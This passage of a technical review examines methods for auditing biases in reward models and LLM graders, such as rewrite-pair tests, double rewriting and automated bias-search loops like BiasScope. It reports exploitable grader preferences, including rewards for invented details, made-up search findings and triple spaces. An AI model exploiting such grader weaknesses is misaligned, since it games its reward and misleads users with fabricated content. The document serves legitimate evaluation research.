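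Wedgwood and colleagues' first finding is that the graders preferred refusals of sensitive requests more often than people did, as earlier studies had found. But the people came from LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment, and LMArena's voters strongly disfavour refusals even of toxic requests. The same graders might look much less biased compared with HH-RLHF's annotators.

Wedgwood and colleagues also report that graders are biased towards answers that emphasise concreteness and empathy in approaching new situations. People on Community Alignment already favoured concrete suggestions by 36 points, so the graders may only be more consistent about a preference that people share. But those people disfavoured a focus on emotions and empathy by 5 points, so a grader's preference for empathy could be the opposite of theirs. This comparison is loose, because the features come from different autoencoders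 and Community Alignment supplied only part of the data.

The gaps were larger on specialised questions from Reddit, where agreement was about 30%. Wedgwood and colleagues tested only gpt-5.1 on these questions. On academic advice, it favoured longer and more formal comments, while Reddit users tended to prefer concise and informal ones. On legal advice, one feature described answers that clarify facts or explain formal processes instead of suggesting self-help measures such as surveillance equipment or lawsuits. Its win-rate difference was about 16 points higher for gpt-5.1 than for Reddit users. The gap was about the same for a feature describing detailed, specific advice that goes beyond telling the user to contact the police.

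Wedgwood and colleagues interpret both results as caution by the grader. That fits the first feature well, but the second could equally reflect a preference for detail, which gpt-5.1 also showed on the academic questions. Controlling for word count removes only part of that preference's effect. Reddit users also gave high ratings to bot replies that point to outside resources, while gpt-5.1 strongly disfavoured those replies.

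### Whether Reddit votes are a fair comparison

Reddit voters and the grader answer different questions. The voters are mostly passers-by who see a whole thread of comments with their scores, and they can upvote a reply because it is funny or because they agree with it. The grader sees two comments on their own and picks one. The Reddit data also differ from the general data in topic, and the comments come from people rather than chatbots, so we can't attribute the drop in agreement from 70% to 30% to any one of these differences.

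Timing is another problem, since an early comment has longer to collect votes. A later comment that still scored higher is better evidence of a preference. The documentation for the first version of the Reddit dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, is inconsistent about whether the winning comment had to be the later one. Wedgwood and colleagues used the second version, and its timestamps are worth checking before relying on it. Movva and colleagues made their own Reddit comparison stricter by requiring the winning comment to have at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other comment.

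Votes selected this way are far from random. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on them reached an AUC of 0.833, the highest of the five datasets on which they compared predictions. Noise also couldn't explain 30% agreement, because random votes would pull agreement towards 50%. Either gpt-5.1 and the voters favour opposite qualities in most pairs, or there is a fault in the data.

Reversed human labels would produce exactly this figure, because a true agreement of 70%, the same as on the general data, would appear as 30%. Every human preference would then have the wrong sign, and the 16-point gaps would change too. The results of Movva and colleagues don't settle whether the labels are reversed. They also found that Reddit users like informal language, but the 29-point preference for long explanations or anecdotes is hard to reconcile with a general preference for brevity.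 Their data covered many more forums, so real disagreement on legal and academic questions remains possible. Reading a few dozen pairs next to their vote counts would show whether the labels are reversed.

Even if the labels are correct, the votes measure only what a forum likes. To find out whether gpt-5.1 is too cautious about legal advice, it would be better to give lawyers the same instructions as the grader and have them choose between the same comments without seeing the votes.

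## Testing a feature by rewriting the answer

To test whether a feature causes a grader's preference, the analyst edits an answer to change only that feature, has the grader judge both versions, and averages the difference over many answers. The two versions, called a rewrite pair, share a topic, an argument and any factual errors, so none of these can explain why the grader prefers one version.

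Editing thousands of answers by hand would take too long, so researchers use a language model to rewrite them. But a model told to add bullet points may also fix the spelling, and the grader may give a higher score because of the spelling.

### Two measures of a preference

Wang and colleagues define one measure for each kind of grader. For a reward model, the strength of its preference for feature A is

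R(A) = average of [score with A − score without A].

For a grader that compares two answers, it is

J(A) = average of [1 if the version with A wins, 0.5 for a tie, 0 if it loses].

A grader with no preference on average has an R(A) of 0 or a J(A) of 50%. A J(A) of 60% corresponds to a win-rate difference of about 20 percentage points in the regressions.

A feature can raise the average score and still lose most pairs, or the reverse. Suppose adding a joke lowers the score by 0.2 in three pairs and raises it by 1.0 in a fourth. R(A) is then +0.1, although the version with the joke wins only one pair in four. R(A) also depends on the reward model's units, so an analyst comparing reward models should first divide each model's R(A) by the standard deviation of that model's scores. A comparison grader should see the two versions in random order.

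### Keeping the rest of the answer unchanged

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) says that changing only one feature of an answer perfectly is intractable, and treats a language model's rewrites as approximations. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses a set of answers to 142 questions in which GPT-4 added either references or emojis and formatting, and warns that these rewrites can also rephrase or expand the answer. If a grader scores the rewritten version higher, it may be rewarding the extra content.

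Strict instructions help keep the rewriter from changing more than the feature being tested. Wang and colleagues tell it to make minimal edits and to leave mistakes and harmful content alone unless the feature requires a change. It must also keep the answer's approximate length, style and tone, so that a preference for length isn't mistaken for a preference for the feature. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) narrows the edit further by having a language model quote the passages that show the feature, so that the rewriter can focus on them. Software can then check the result. *DynaCF* (2026) discards an edit if it shares too few words with the original or, for some kinds of task, if it changes a number.

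Using several rewriters shows whether a result depends on how one model rewrites. Wang and colleagues used small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. When the edit was to end with "Hope this helps!", which leaves almost no room for variation, the three rewriters gave R(A) values between +0.88 and +0.96. When the edit was to use long bullets in lists of video ideas, which can be done in many ways, they gave +6.37, +0.27 and +0.99. Wang and colleagues treat an effect as established only if it is significant for at least two of the three rewriters.

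Another problem with the long bullets was that only 77.3% of the rewrites contained them, while 29.7% of the originals already did. The difference was therefore about 48 percentage points instead of 100, which would make a real effect look about half its true size.

Using several rewriters doesn't reveal a fault they all share, such as fixing typos while making the intended edit. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate how cleanly the edits isolated their features, and 95–99% of each rewriter's edits scored 9 or 10 out of 10. But GPT-5-mini was also one of the rewriters, so it may not have marked down unintended changes that it tends to make itself.

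If the rewriter leaves traces in the text, the analyst can have it rewrite both answers so that both carry them. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses Gemini-2.0-Flash to edit both answers in each pair. Wang and colleagues' formal definition also has the rewriter produce both versions, with and without the feature. In their main tests, though, they saved money by using the unedited original as the version without the feature, since most originals lacked it. Any general polish the rewriter adds in those tests therefore counts towards R(A).

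### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this polish with a second rewrite. The rewriter first adds the feature, then takes it out again. The analyst ignores the original's score and compares the two rewritten versions:

| Version | Has the feature | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 6.0 |
| Rewrite | Yes | 7.0 |
| Rewritten back | No | 6.6 |

Comparing the rewrite that adds the feature with the original answer gives a naive effect of 7.0 − 6.0 = 1.0. But the second rewrite, which removes the feature again, still scores 0.6 more than the original. Neither has the feature, so that part of the gain must come from other changes. Comparing the two rewrites gives the corrected effect, 7.0 − 6.6 = 0.4. If the original answer already has the feature, the rewriter removes it and then puts it back.

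This correction is exact on average if the rewriter's side changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and if their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's own effect. The first condition fails if the rewriter invents facts when it lengthens an answer and deletes them when it shortens one.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o, their rewriter, fixed the typos without being told to. The reward model gave one of these reviews −7.6. It gave −5.6 both to a version rewritten to start with a consonant and to that version rewritten to start with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2 points for starting with a vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0. Over the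 whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

If the rewriter's polish raises every score by 0.6, adding the feature to half of the answers and removing it from the other half cancels the error, because the polish inflates the measured effect by 0.6 in one half and reduces it by 0.6 in the other. This wouldn't have worked in the typo test, where only the reviews that started with a vowel had typos to fix.

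The correction can be large on ordinary answers too. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen forum answers that GPT-4o made longer or shorter, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives an average length effect of 0.019, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0.002. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference shows why using a single rewrite is risky. The second rewrite is also cheap, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

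### The formatting check on Skywork-V2-8B

Wang and colleagues tested their method on seven formatting and style features before using it to search for unknown biases. The grader was Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model in which they also found the preference for triple spaces. They measured R(A) on 512 prompts from a broad mix of datasets and on 64 synthetic prompts asking for how-to guides to everyday tasks. The margins are 95% intervals pooled across the three rewriters.

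| Feature | R(A), mixed prompts | R(A), how-to prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 ± 0.09 | +1.04 ± 0.17 |
| Lists | +0.02 ± 0.14 | +2.30 ± 0.28 |
| Italics | −0.60 ± 0.10 | −0.74 ± 0.17 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 ± 0.10 | −0.64 ± 0.18 |
| Links | −0.84 ± 0.14 | −0.10 ± 0.18 |
| Affirmative opening, such as "Sure" | −0.48 ± 0.08 | −0.86 ± 0.16 |
| Emojis | −2.20 ± 0.16 | −1.48 ± 0.20 |

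The reward model favoured only bold text on the mixed prompts, but on the how-to prompts it favoured lists as well, and much more strongly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score lead of 2.30 gives an answer a 91% chance of winning, while a lead of 0.39 gives it a 60% chance.

The margins may be too narrow if the calculation treats three rewrites of one answer as independent. At worst they should be about 1.7 times as wide, which wouldn't change either conclusion. The grader's general preference for rewritten text couldn't explain the result for lists, since no other feature's R(A) changed by as much as 0.8 between the two sets of prompts. But numbered steps may well make a how-to guide better, so a high R(A) doesn't by itself show that this preference is a bias.

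### Comparing graders with people on the same pairs

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) counts any systematic change in score as bias if the edit preserves the answer's facts and logic. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead show the same rewrite pairs to people and use their choices as the standard.

They tested length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o wrote the answers and rewrote them twice, following the method of Reber and colleagues. The graders were four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, and three chat models: Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people also judged each pair, by majority vote.

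The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, and people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models chose jargon more than twice as often as people did, but treating 50% as neutral would wrongly suggest that they slightly disliked it. They chose the version with list structure 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, so this strong preference isn't a bias relative to human choices.

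The paper prints the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the "unstructured" versions in the structure pairs could have kept their lists.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the reward models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of individual pairs. This figure is harder to interpret, because people disagreed with each other too. On the length pairs, their agreement was 71.9% on a scale where a two-to-one vote counts as 67% and a unanimous vote as 100%, so only about one vote in six was unanimous. People choosing at random would score between 71% and 75%, depending on how often they declared ties. The majority vote on a single length pair is therefore weak evidence about which version is better. The overall lean towards shorter versions is more reliable, because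 the shorter version won in about 59 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority.

Researchers can also use rewrites to weaken a preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o add a feature to answers that people had rejected, then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature. The average gap between the reward models' rate of choosing a feature and people's rate fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. If GPT-4o had edited only one answer in each test pair, a reward model could have passed the test by learning to give lower scores to anything GPT-4o had edited. Double rewriting makes that unlikely here, because GPT-4o had edited both answers.

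Disagreement with people on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. For vagueness it fell by 22.7 points, with a 95% interval from 9.4 to 36.0. For length it fell by 3.4 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0, so the training may not have helped there.

### Testing the explanation of a single verdict

He et al. use rewriting to check explanations of why a reward model scored one answer above another. If the explanation is "gives the steps in order", the rewriter adds ordered steps to the lower-scoring answer and removes them from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the other's falls. Requiring both changes guards against a rewriter that improves every answer it edits, since that would raise both scores.

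He and colleagues tested three explanations for each of 300 pairs of answers, and repeated the test on three reward models. GPT-4o's explanations passed in both directions 35–38% of the time. Explanations from smaller models, which they had trained on the results of earlier rewrites, passed 38–48% of the time. If each score moved up or down at random, 25% would pass. Most explanations that sound plausible to a language model therefore fail when someone edits the answers, which is a good reason not to trust a feature's description without this kind of test.

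An explanation can fail this test and still be right, because the rewriter may have made the edit badly or the feature may matter only in combination with another. The test only requires the score to change in the right direction, so an explanation can pass even if it accounts for a tiny part of the score difference.

### When rewriting fails

Some features can't be changed without changing something else. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example of lengthening a sentence on the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and a drop in the stress hormone cortisol. A grader that prefers it could be rewarding either the length or the new information. Rewriting twice doesn't help, because the rewriter removes the added information when it shortens the answer again. Padding the sentence with repetition would keep the information constant, but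 it would test for a preference for repetition, and longer answers usually differ from shorter ones in other ways.

Other features make no sense for some answers. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a neutral question about whether a user wanted clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, the options were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Another answer asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". Told to make this more positive, GPT-4o explained the service instead, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. GPT-4o kept the explanation when it made the tone negative again, and the score fell only to 0.094. Comparing the two rewrites with each other reduces the apparent effect from 0.031 to 0.014, but neither rewrite asks for clarification, so the comparison doesn't test the sentiment of such a request.

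Reber and colleagues say there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite, and recommend reading the rewrites. They drop datasets in which the feature is often poorly defined. An analyst could instead drop only the answers where it is poorly defined, as long as the choice of answers doesn't depend on the grader's scores. The estimate then applies only to the remaining answers.

An edit can also change only the intended feature and still produce text that no model would write. In one rewrite by Wang and colleagues, the assistant refuses to help a user dodge a speeding ticket, then lists common mistakes that lead to getting caught. A reward model's training data probably contains few answers like this, so its score for one may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary refusals. The triple-space edit is an extreme case. It isolates its feature almost perfectly, but Wang and colleagues point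 out that a language model trained on these scores may never learn the habit, because it hardly ever writes that way already.

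## Using a language model to propose and test biases

An analyst can test any feature described in words by rewriting answers to change that feature. The description can come from an autoencoder or a language model. A language model can read some answers with the grader's scores, guess which features raise the scores, and test each guess by rewriting answers. The analyst keeps the guesses that the tests support, asks for variations on them, and repeats the process.

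Inverse Constitutional AI, a forerunner from 2024, has a language model propose principles, such as a preference for the more concise answer, that could explain a set of choices. It merges similar principles and keeps those that best help a language model reproduce the choices. The principles it finds fit the choices, but it can't show that the principles caused them because it doesn't edit any answers.

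### The search loop

Wang and colleagues used rewriting to search for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model from the formatting check. They define A as a bias if R(A) is above 0 for the reward model and J(A) is below 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They searched 20 topics separately, such as Python debugging, dream interpretation and ideas for TikTok videos, because a preference may appear on only one kind of prompt. A language model wrote the prompts for each topic. The search then ran as follows:

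1. Six open-weight models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and suggests features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. The researchers reverse the scores it sees, so that the reward model's favourites look like the worst answers, which encourages it to describe faults. They also don't mention reward models, so that it is less likely to repeat well-known biases.
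3. A language model groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group, leaving 64 candidates.
4. GPT-5-mini adds each candidate feature to existing answers, and the reward model scores the results. The search drops up to 40% of the candidates, starting with those that lower the score most. Claude then judges the remaining rewrites against the originals, and the search drops up to 30%, starting with those Claude likes best.
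5. The search keeps 16 candidates that combine a high R(A) with a low J(A).
6. A language model writes four variations of each of the 16. The old candidates and their variations then go through steps 4 and 5 on new prompts.

Step 6 happens four times, and the last round keeps ten candidates instead of 16. The search uses two measures at once, giving priority to candidates that no other candidate beats on both. Suppose three candidates have an R(A) of +0.9, +0.4 and +0.3 and a J(A) of 22%, 3% and 10%. The second beats the third on both measures, with a higher R(A) and a lower J(A), so the search drops the third first. Neither of the other two beats the other on both, so both can stay.

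Each topic gets 320 candidates. Testing them takes up to about 11,000 rewrites if GPT-5-mini edits one answer per prompt. The calls to Claude are the main expense, so using the reward model to eliminate some candidates first saves money.

With so many candidates, some will look like biases by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore retested the remaining candidates on held-out prompts with three different rewriters and corrected for the number of tests. They then removed by hand duplicates and features that people wouldn't consider undesirable. This left 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics.

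A final test, on prompts that no earlier stage had used, confirmed 10 of the 17 candidates. The requirement that a candidate pass with at least two of the three rewriters applied to both the reward model and Claude. The published p-values include a correction for all 17 candidates, so the second-smallest of the three raw p-values had to be below about 0.0003. A real but modest bias could easily fail such a strict test, so the other seven may still be real.

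The 17 candidates include ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to have run a search and reporting made-up findings, and claiming to learn continuously from conversations. Others are more debatable, such as suggesting that a user who wants a conspiracy theory confirmed see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. Some readers would find that condescending, others considerate.

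### From spelling mistakes to triple spaces

The preference for three spaces between words came from the topic of political events and figures. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, and the search developed the idea from there:

| Round | Candidate | R(A) | Claude's J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Contains minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Contains repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
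| 2 | Contains extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two candidates lowered the reward model's score, so a search that kept only features with a positive R(A) would have stopped there. The search probably kept them because Claude rated them even lower. Doubled words never won a comparison, so no other candidate could do better on J(A).

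The discovery depended on one typo in one sampled answer, so another run of the same search might miss it. Wang and colleagues later tested triple spaces on the other topics, and the reward model favoured them on most topics where users wanted ordinary conversational text.

### Invented details

On prompts about events that never happened, the search proposed another candidate bias, toward short, unsourced quotations attributed to a named official or agency. In one case, the original answer said it was not possible to verify whether an update to the game Elden Ring had enabled play between PlayStation and PC, and the rewriter added a made-up statement from the game's developer.

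Wang and colleagues suspected that this was part of a broader preference for invented details. Before seeing the test results, they wrote a description of that preference themselves, in which they asked for specific false details that weren't obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 ± 0.51 points on average, but Claude chose the version with them only 15.6% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 2.52 points gives an answer a 93% chance of being preferred.

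The effect is large and the fault is serious, because a model trained on these scores could learn to make things up. But the reward model may not favour false details in particular. It can't look anything up, and it may favour answers with specific details over vague ones, whether or not the details are true. Adding true details to answers about real events would show how much of the effect comes from specificity. The case also shows that the search can find a narrow example of a bias without identifying the general bias, which a person then has to recognise.

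### Whether repeating the loop helps

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of generating and testing a total of 320 candidates: five rounds of four variations per candidate, three rounds of eight, and the simpler method of asking for all 320 at once. They scored each method by adding up the R(A) of the biases it found, with a deduction for biases that resembled a stronger one. Five rounds did best and a single round did worst.

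They ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any biases, so the evidence is only suggestive. Part of the advantage may come from retesting. A candidate that survives five rounds has done well on several sets of prompts, while the single-round version picks its finalists after one test on 32 prompts and will let through more candidates that did well by chance. Variation is still clearly useful because, in tests with planted biases, the first step could propose only features that some of the sampled answers already had.

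### Starting from a grader's mistakes

BiasScope, the method of Lai and colleagues, applies a similar loop to prompted graders, using their wrong verdicts as the source of ideas. It starts with a library of seven known biases, including length, position, appeals to authority and emotional tone. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, acts as a teacher. In each round:

1. The teacher picks biases from the library at random and adds them to the wrong answers in RewardBench.
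2. The grader chooses between the right answer and the edited wrong one, and explains its choice.
3. When it chooses wrongly, the researchers ask it to explain its reasoning in more depth.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names the bias behind each mistake and merges similar ones.
5. The teacher adds each new bias to the wrong answers in the 620 pairs of JudgeBench. If the grader's error rate goes up, the bias joins the library.

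Lai and colleagues ran up to four rounds on each of seven open-weight graders. They report that the number of accepted biases ranged from 14 for Qwen3-8B to 48 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding an accepted bias raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. The rise was largest on maths pairs, at 11.1 points.

### Any rise counts as confirmation

BiasScope accepts a bias if the error rate is even slightly higher after the edit than before. If an edit has no real effect but changes a few verdicts at random, the error rate is about as likely to rise as to fall, so BiasScope has roughly a 50% chance of accepting the bias.

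One of the 14 biases accepted for Qwen3-8B is "moral licensing", a term from psychology for feeling entitled to do something wrong after doing something good. The error rate was 37.1% with it and 36.7% without it, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. The error rate on the unedited pairs varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from round to round, so there is no good evidence that this bias exists.

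Luck can't explain the average rise of 6.9 points, though. If a harmless edit changes one verdict in seven at random, the error rate will typically move by about 1.5 points in either direction. The harmless edits that pass would then show an average rise of only about 1.2 points. Most of the accepted edits therefore seem to mislead the graders, although some are probably harmless and passed by luck.

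Lai and colleagues use the same 620 pairs to accept biases and to report their effects, which makes the reported effects somewhat too large. Requiring a significant rise and then confirming it on new pairs would easily fix the rule for accepting biases.

### What the edits change

Even a real rise in errors may have a cause other than the named bias. For example, an edit might accidentally correct the wrong answer. To check for this, Lai and colleagues had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judge whether the two answers in each pair agreed. The answers agreed in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the edited ones, so accidental corrections could explain at most about 2 points of the average rise.

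Length is a bigger concern, because on RewardBench the edits made the wrong answers about 30% longer, even though the teacher's instructions limited length. Lai and colleagues cut the edited answers back to roughly their original length and had two graders judge them again. They did the same with answers that the teacher had deliberately lengthened.

| Wrong answers shown to the grader | Error rate, LLaMA | Error rate, Mistral |
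|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| With biases added | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| With biases added, then cut | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Deliberately lengthened | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| Deliberately lengthened, then cut | 24.6% | 29.9% |

Cutting the answers reduced the rise in error rate from 21.5 points to 3.0 for LLaMA and from 20.0 to 1.4 for Mistral. This suggests that the extra text matters a lot, although Lai and colleagues conclude that length isn't the key factor in the rise, because some of it remains.

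The test probably overstates the role of length, because cutting an answer can remove its conclusion. A grader may then reject the answer as incomplete, which hides the effect of any bias still in it. For LLaMA, the effect of the biases at equal length is therefore probably between 3.0 and 21.5 points. Discarding edits that change the length by more than a few percent would give a better estimate.

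The test also needs a control for the effect of rewriting alone. The teacher is much larger than the graders, so its version of a wrong answer may be more convincing whatever bias it adds. This might explain why the list for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes both a "complexity bias" towards complicated explanations and a "simplification bias" towards simple ones. The grader could prefer complicated explanations on some questions and simple ones on others, but both biases could also pass the test because the teacher writes well. Having the teacher rephrase the wrong answers without adding any bias would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

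### What the number of biases means

The number of accepted biases isn't a good measure of how biased a grader is. The 14 accepted for Qwen3-8B include both "educational value bias" and "educational bias", as well as separate entries for elaboration, explanation and information. They also include length bias, which was already in the starting library.

The number of biases found also depends on the teacher. Qwen2.5-72B found 29 biases in LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-120B found 19 and GPT-OSS-20B found 9. The number also grows with the amount of data. On RM-Bench, another set of answer pairs, one round found 12 biases in Mistral-7B from a quarter of the data and 27 from all of it.

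Lai and colleagues found 48 biases in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 27 in the 7-billion version and 19 in the 14-billion version. They take this as a sign that stronger graders are less affected by bias. But a stronger grader also makes fewer mistakes for the teacher to read. The biases accepted for the 14-billion version also raised its error rate by 10.1 points on average, compared with 4.7 for the 7-billion version.

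Some of the bias names seem to come from the teacher's knowledge of human psychology. "Confirmation bias", for instance, describes how someone reasons, so it isn't clear what the teacher adds to an answer to test for it. Other names reflect a single odd example. In a separate run that started from five social biases, the list for Mistral-7B included "speciesism", with a description about a pufferfish's fitness for public office.

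### Retraining and JudgeBench-Pro

If the discovered biases are real, training a grader to resist them should make it more accurate. Lai and colleagues took a public set of preference pairs and had the teacher add the biases to the rejected answers. They then trained two graders to prefer the chosen answers, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs without a separate reward model.

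Mistral-7B's error rate on RewardBench was 14.3% before training, 20.6% after training on the ordinary pairs and 13.3% after training on the edited ones. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the figures were 21.5%, 23.2% and 20.3%. The edited pairs were clearly better training data than the ordinary ones, but they reduced errors by only about 1 point compared with no training. Errors on safety questions rose from 13.6% to 20.2% for Mistral and from 13.5% to 15.4% for LLaMA. BiasScope had also found the biases using RewardBench, so the small overall gain might not carry over to other data.

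Lai and colleagues also used the method to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten biased versions of each of JudgeBench's 620 pairs and kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly in both answer orders. After human checkers removed pairs whose two answers were equivalent, 1,178 remained. GPT-4o's error rate was 36.7% on JudgeBench and 74.7% on JudgeBench-Pro. Doubao-Seed-1.6 did best of the five graders tested, with error rates of 11.9% and 20.4%. The average increase was 25.9 points.

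This increase combines the effect of the biases with the effect of how the pairs were selected. Even if the edits had done nothing, any pair that Qwen3-32B already misjudged would have entered the new benchmark up to ten times, while the easy pairs would have dropped out, so other graders would probably have done worse too. Testing the five graders on the unedited versions of the retained pairs would separate the two effects. Length is less of a problem here, because the edited answers are only 8.4% longer than the originals.

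The ten biases came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small grader, so the benchmark gives some evidence that a search that takes little compute can find weaknesses in larger graders. It is unclear how well this works for newer graders, since all five graders in the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier.

### Starting from disagreements with people

Open-ended questions rarely have known correct answers, so *Auditing the Judge* uses human choices instead. Its method, HUB-J, looks for biases in the pairs where the grader and people disagree. It then measures each bias on pairs where they agree, by editing the input and recording how the grader's decisions change. It uses regression to estimate how much each bias contributed to a verdict and subtracts that amount, without retraining the grader. The paper reports that this consistently reduces the number of verdicts that flip because of a bias.

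When human choices are the standard, starting from disagreements keeps the search focused on what matters. But people's choices are noisy, so many disagreements have no interesting cause. A language model asked to explain one will usually still come up with a reason, which makes the measurement step essential. Like controlling for length in a regression, the correction can also remove useful information along with the bias.

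### Training a model to explain scores

He and colleagues use their two-way rewriting test to train a small model that explains a reward model's scores. The small model first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, then learns in a second stage to prefer explanations that passed the test in both directions. With one reward model, the smallest explainer's success rate rose from 32% after imitation to 48% after the second stage.

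In one example, a reward model scored two wrong answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. One answer gave v = 24 with worked steps, and the other gave just v = 4. The worked answer scored much higher. The explainer's hypothesis was that the reward model gives higher scores to step-by-step explanations. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6.

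To look for general biases, He and colleagues collected explanations for 50 pairs and had GPT-5.5 group and filter them. This produced six candidates:

- padding
- polished, formal wording
- repeating the user's own details
- adding related topics
- sounding more definite
- giving a numerical level of confidence

Most of these biases are familiar. The explainer may have learned to look for them, because its training data included two collections added to cover known ways of exploiting reward models. One of these collections was the rewrite pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

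The researchers then added the six features to rejected answers and trained the reward models on the results. As a control, they also trained each reward model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data, as BiasScope's retraining test does. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial features, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Ordinary data alone raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the discovered biases. The discovered biases made more difference on a second test, JudgeBiasBench, where they raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data.

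### Using the reasons graders write

Prompted graders can also describe what they see in each pair. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, treat these descriptions as data. A language model compares many pairs of texts, naming the features on which they differ and which text has more of each. A second call groups the different wordings into shared features. A statistical model then gives every text a score on every feature, using two formulas:

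P(feature mentioned) = sigmoid(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)

P(first text named as stronger, if mentioned) = sigmoid(Δ + β)

Here Δ is the first text's score on the feature minus the second's. The term log(2 cosh Δ) grows with the size of the gap between the scores, whichever text scores higher. The number γ represents how readily the language model mentions the feature, and β represents any bias towards the text shown first. With γ = −2 and β = 0, the language model mentions the feature in 21% of pairs with no gap and in 73% of pairs with a gap of 3. When it mentions a gap of 3, it correctly names the higher-scoring text 95% of the time. Not mentioning the feature is therefore evidence of a small gap.

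Arnaudo and colleagues tested this on 200 artificial cover letters containing 16 features that the method was supposed to find. It found all 16 for $3.45. A simpler approach, giving GPT-5.4 all the letters at once and asking for features, found 13 for $0.26. Repeated scoring raised the cost of the simpler approach to $3.42, but it still found only 13 because GPT-5.4 had never proposed the other three. The researchers had made the features almost independent of each other and of length, which makes them easier to separate than the features of ordinary chatbot answers.

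On real debates from Reddit, 16 features that passed the method's reliability checks correctly predicted, 62.1% of the time, which of two replies had changed someone's mind. Reply length alone was right 59.3% of the time, and the margins of error overlap. These features describe how texts differ, so an analyst still has to find out which ones affect a grader's verdicts. Arnaudo and colleagues extend the method to auditing a language model's own decisions.

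An audit of a grader's written reasons can find only the biases the grader mentions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* looks for influences that a model leaves out of its reasoning. Language models suggest biases that might affect a task, and the method creates versions of each input with and without the relevant property. It starts with small samples and moves to larger ones, dropping unpromising candidates early and correcting for the number of tests. It reports a bias only if the property significantly changes the model's decisions and the model doesn't cite it in its reasoning.

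The researchers applied this procedure to six language models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They found that Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing affected the decisions. They also found effects of gender, race, religion and ethnicity, which earlier studies had identified by hand. None of these tasks involves grading answers, but the procedure would also work with a grader that explains its verdicts.

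### Compared with embeddings

The embedding method needs thousands of verdicts, but once an analyst has trained the autoencoder, auditing another grader requires only that grader's verdicts on the same pairs. The search by Wang and colleagues has to rewrite and score answers again for every grader and topic. Jiang and colleagues also found the autoencoder cheaper when they compared chatbots.

An autoencoder processes every pair in a dataset and shows how common each feature is, but it can't find features that don't vary in that dataset. A language model can propose variations that no answer contains, such as triple spaces, but it reads only a small sample and may miss features that matter. Wang and colleagues found no biases for 13 of their 20 topics. They also looked for undesirable autoencoder features that raise the reward. This was less fruitful in early experiments, though they still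 consider it viable.

A language model can always propose another plausible bias, so its proposals need strict testing. In Movva and colleagues' test on human choices, such proposals predicted the choices less often than autoencoder features did. Testing a proposed bias by rewriting responses gives better evidence than a correlation with choices, but only if the rule for accepting the bias is strict. Seven of Wang and colleagues' 17 candidate biases failed the last test, although all 17 had passed an earlier one.

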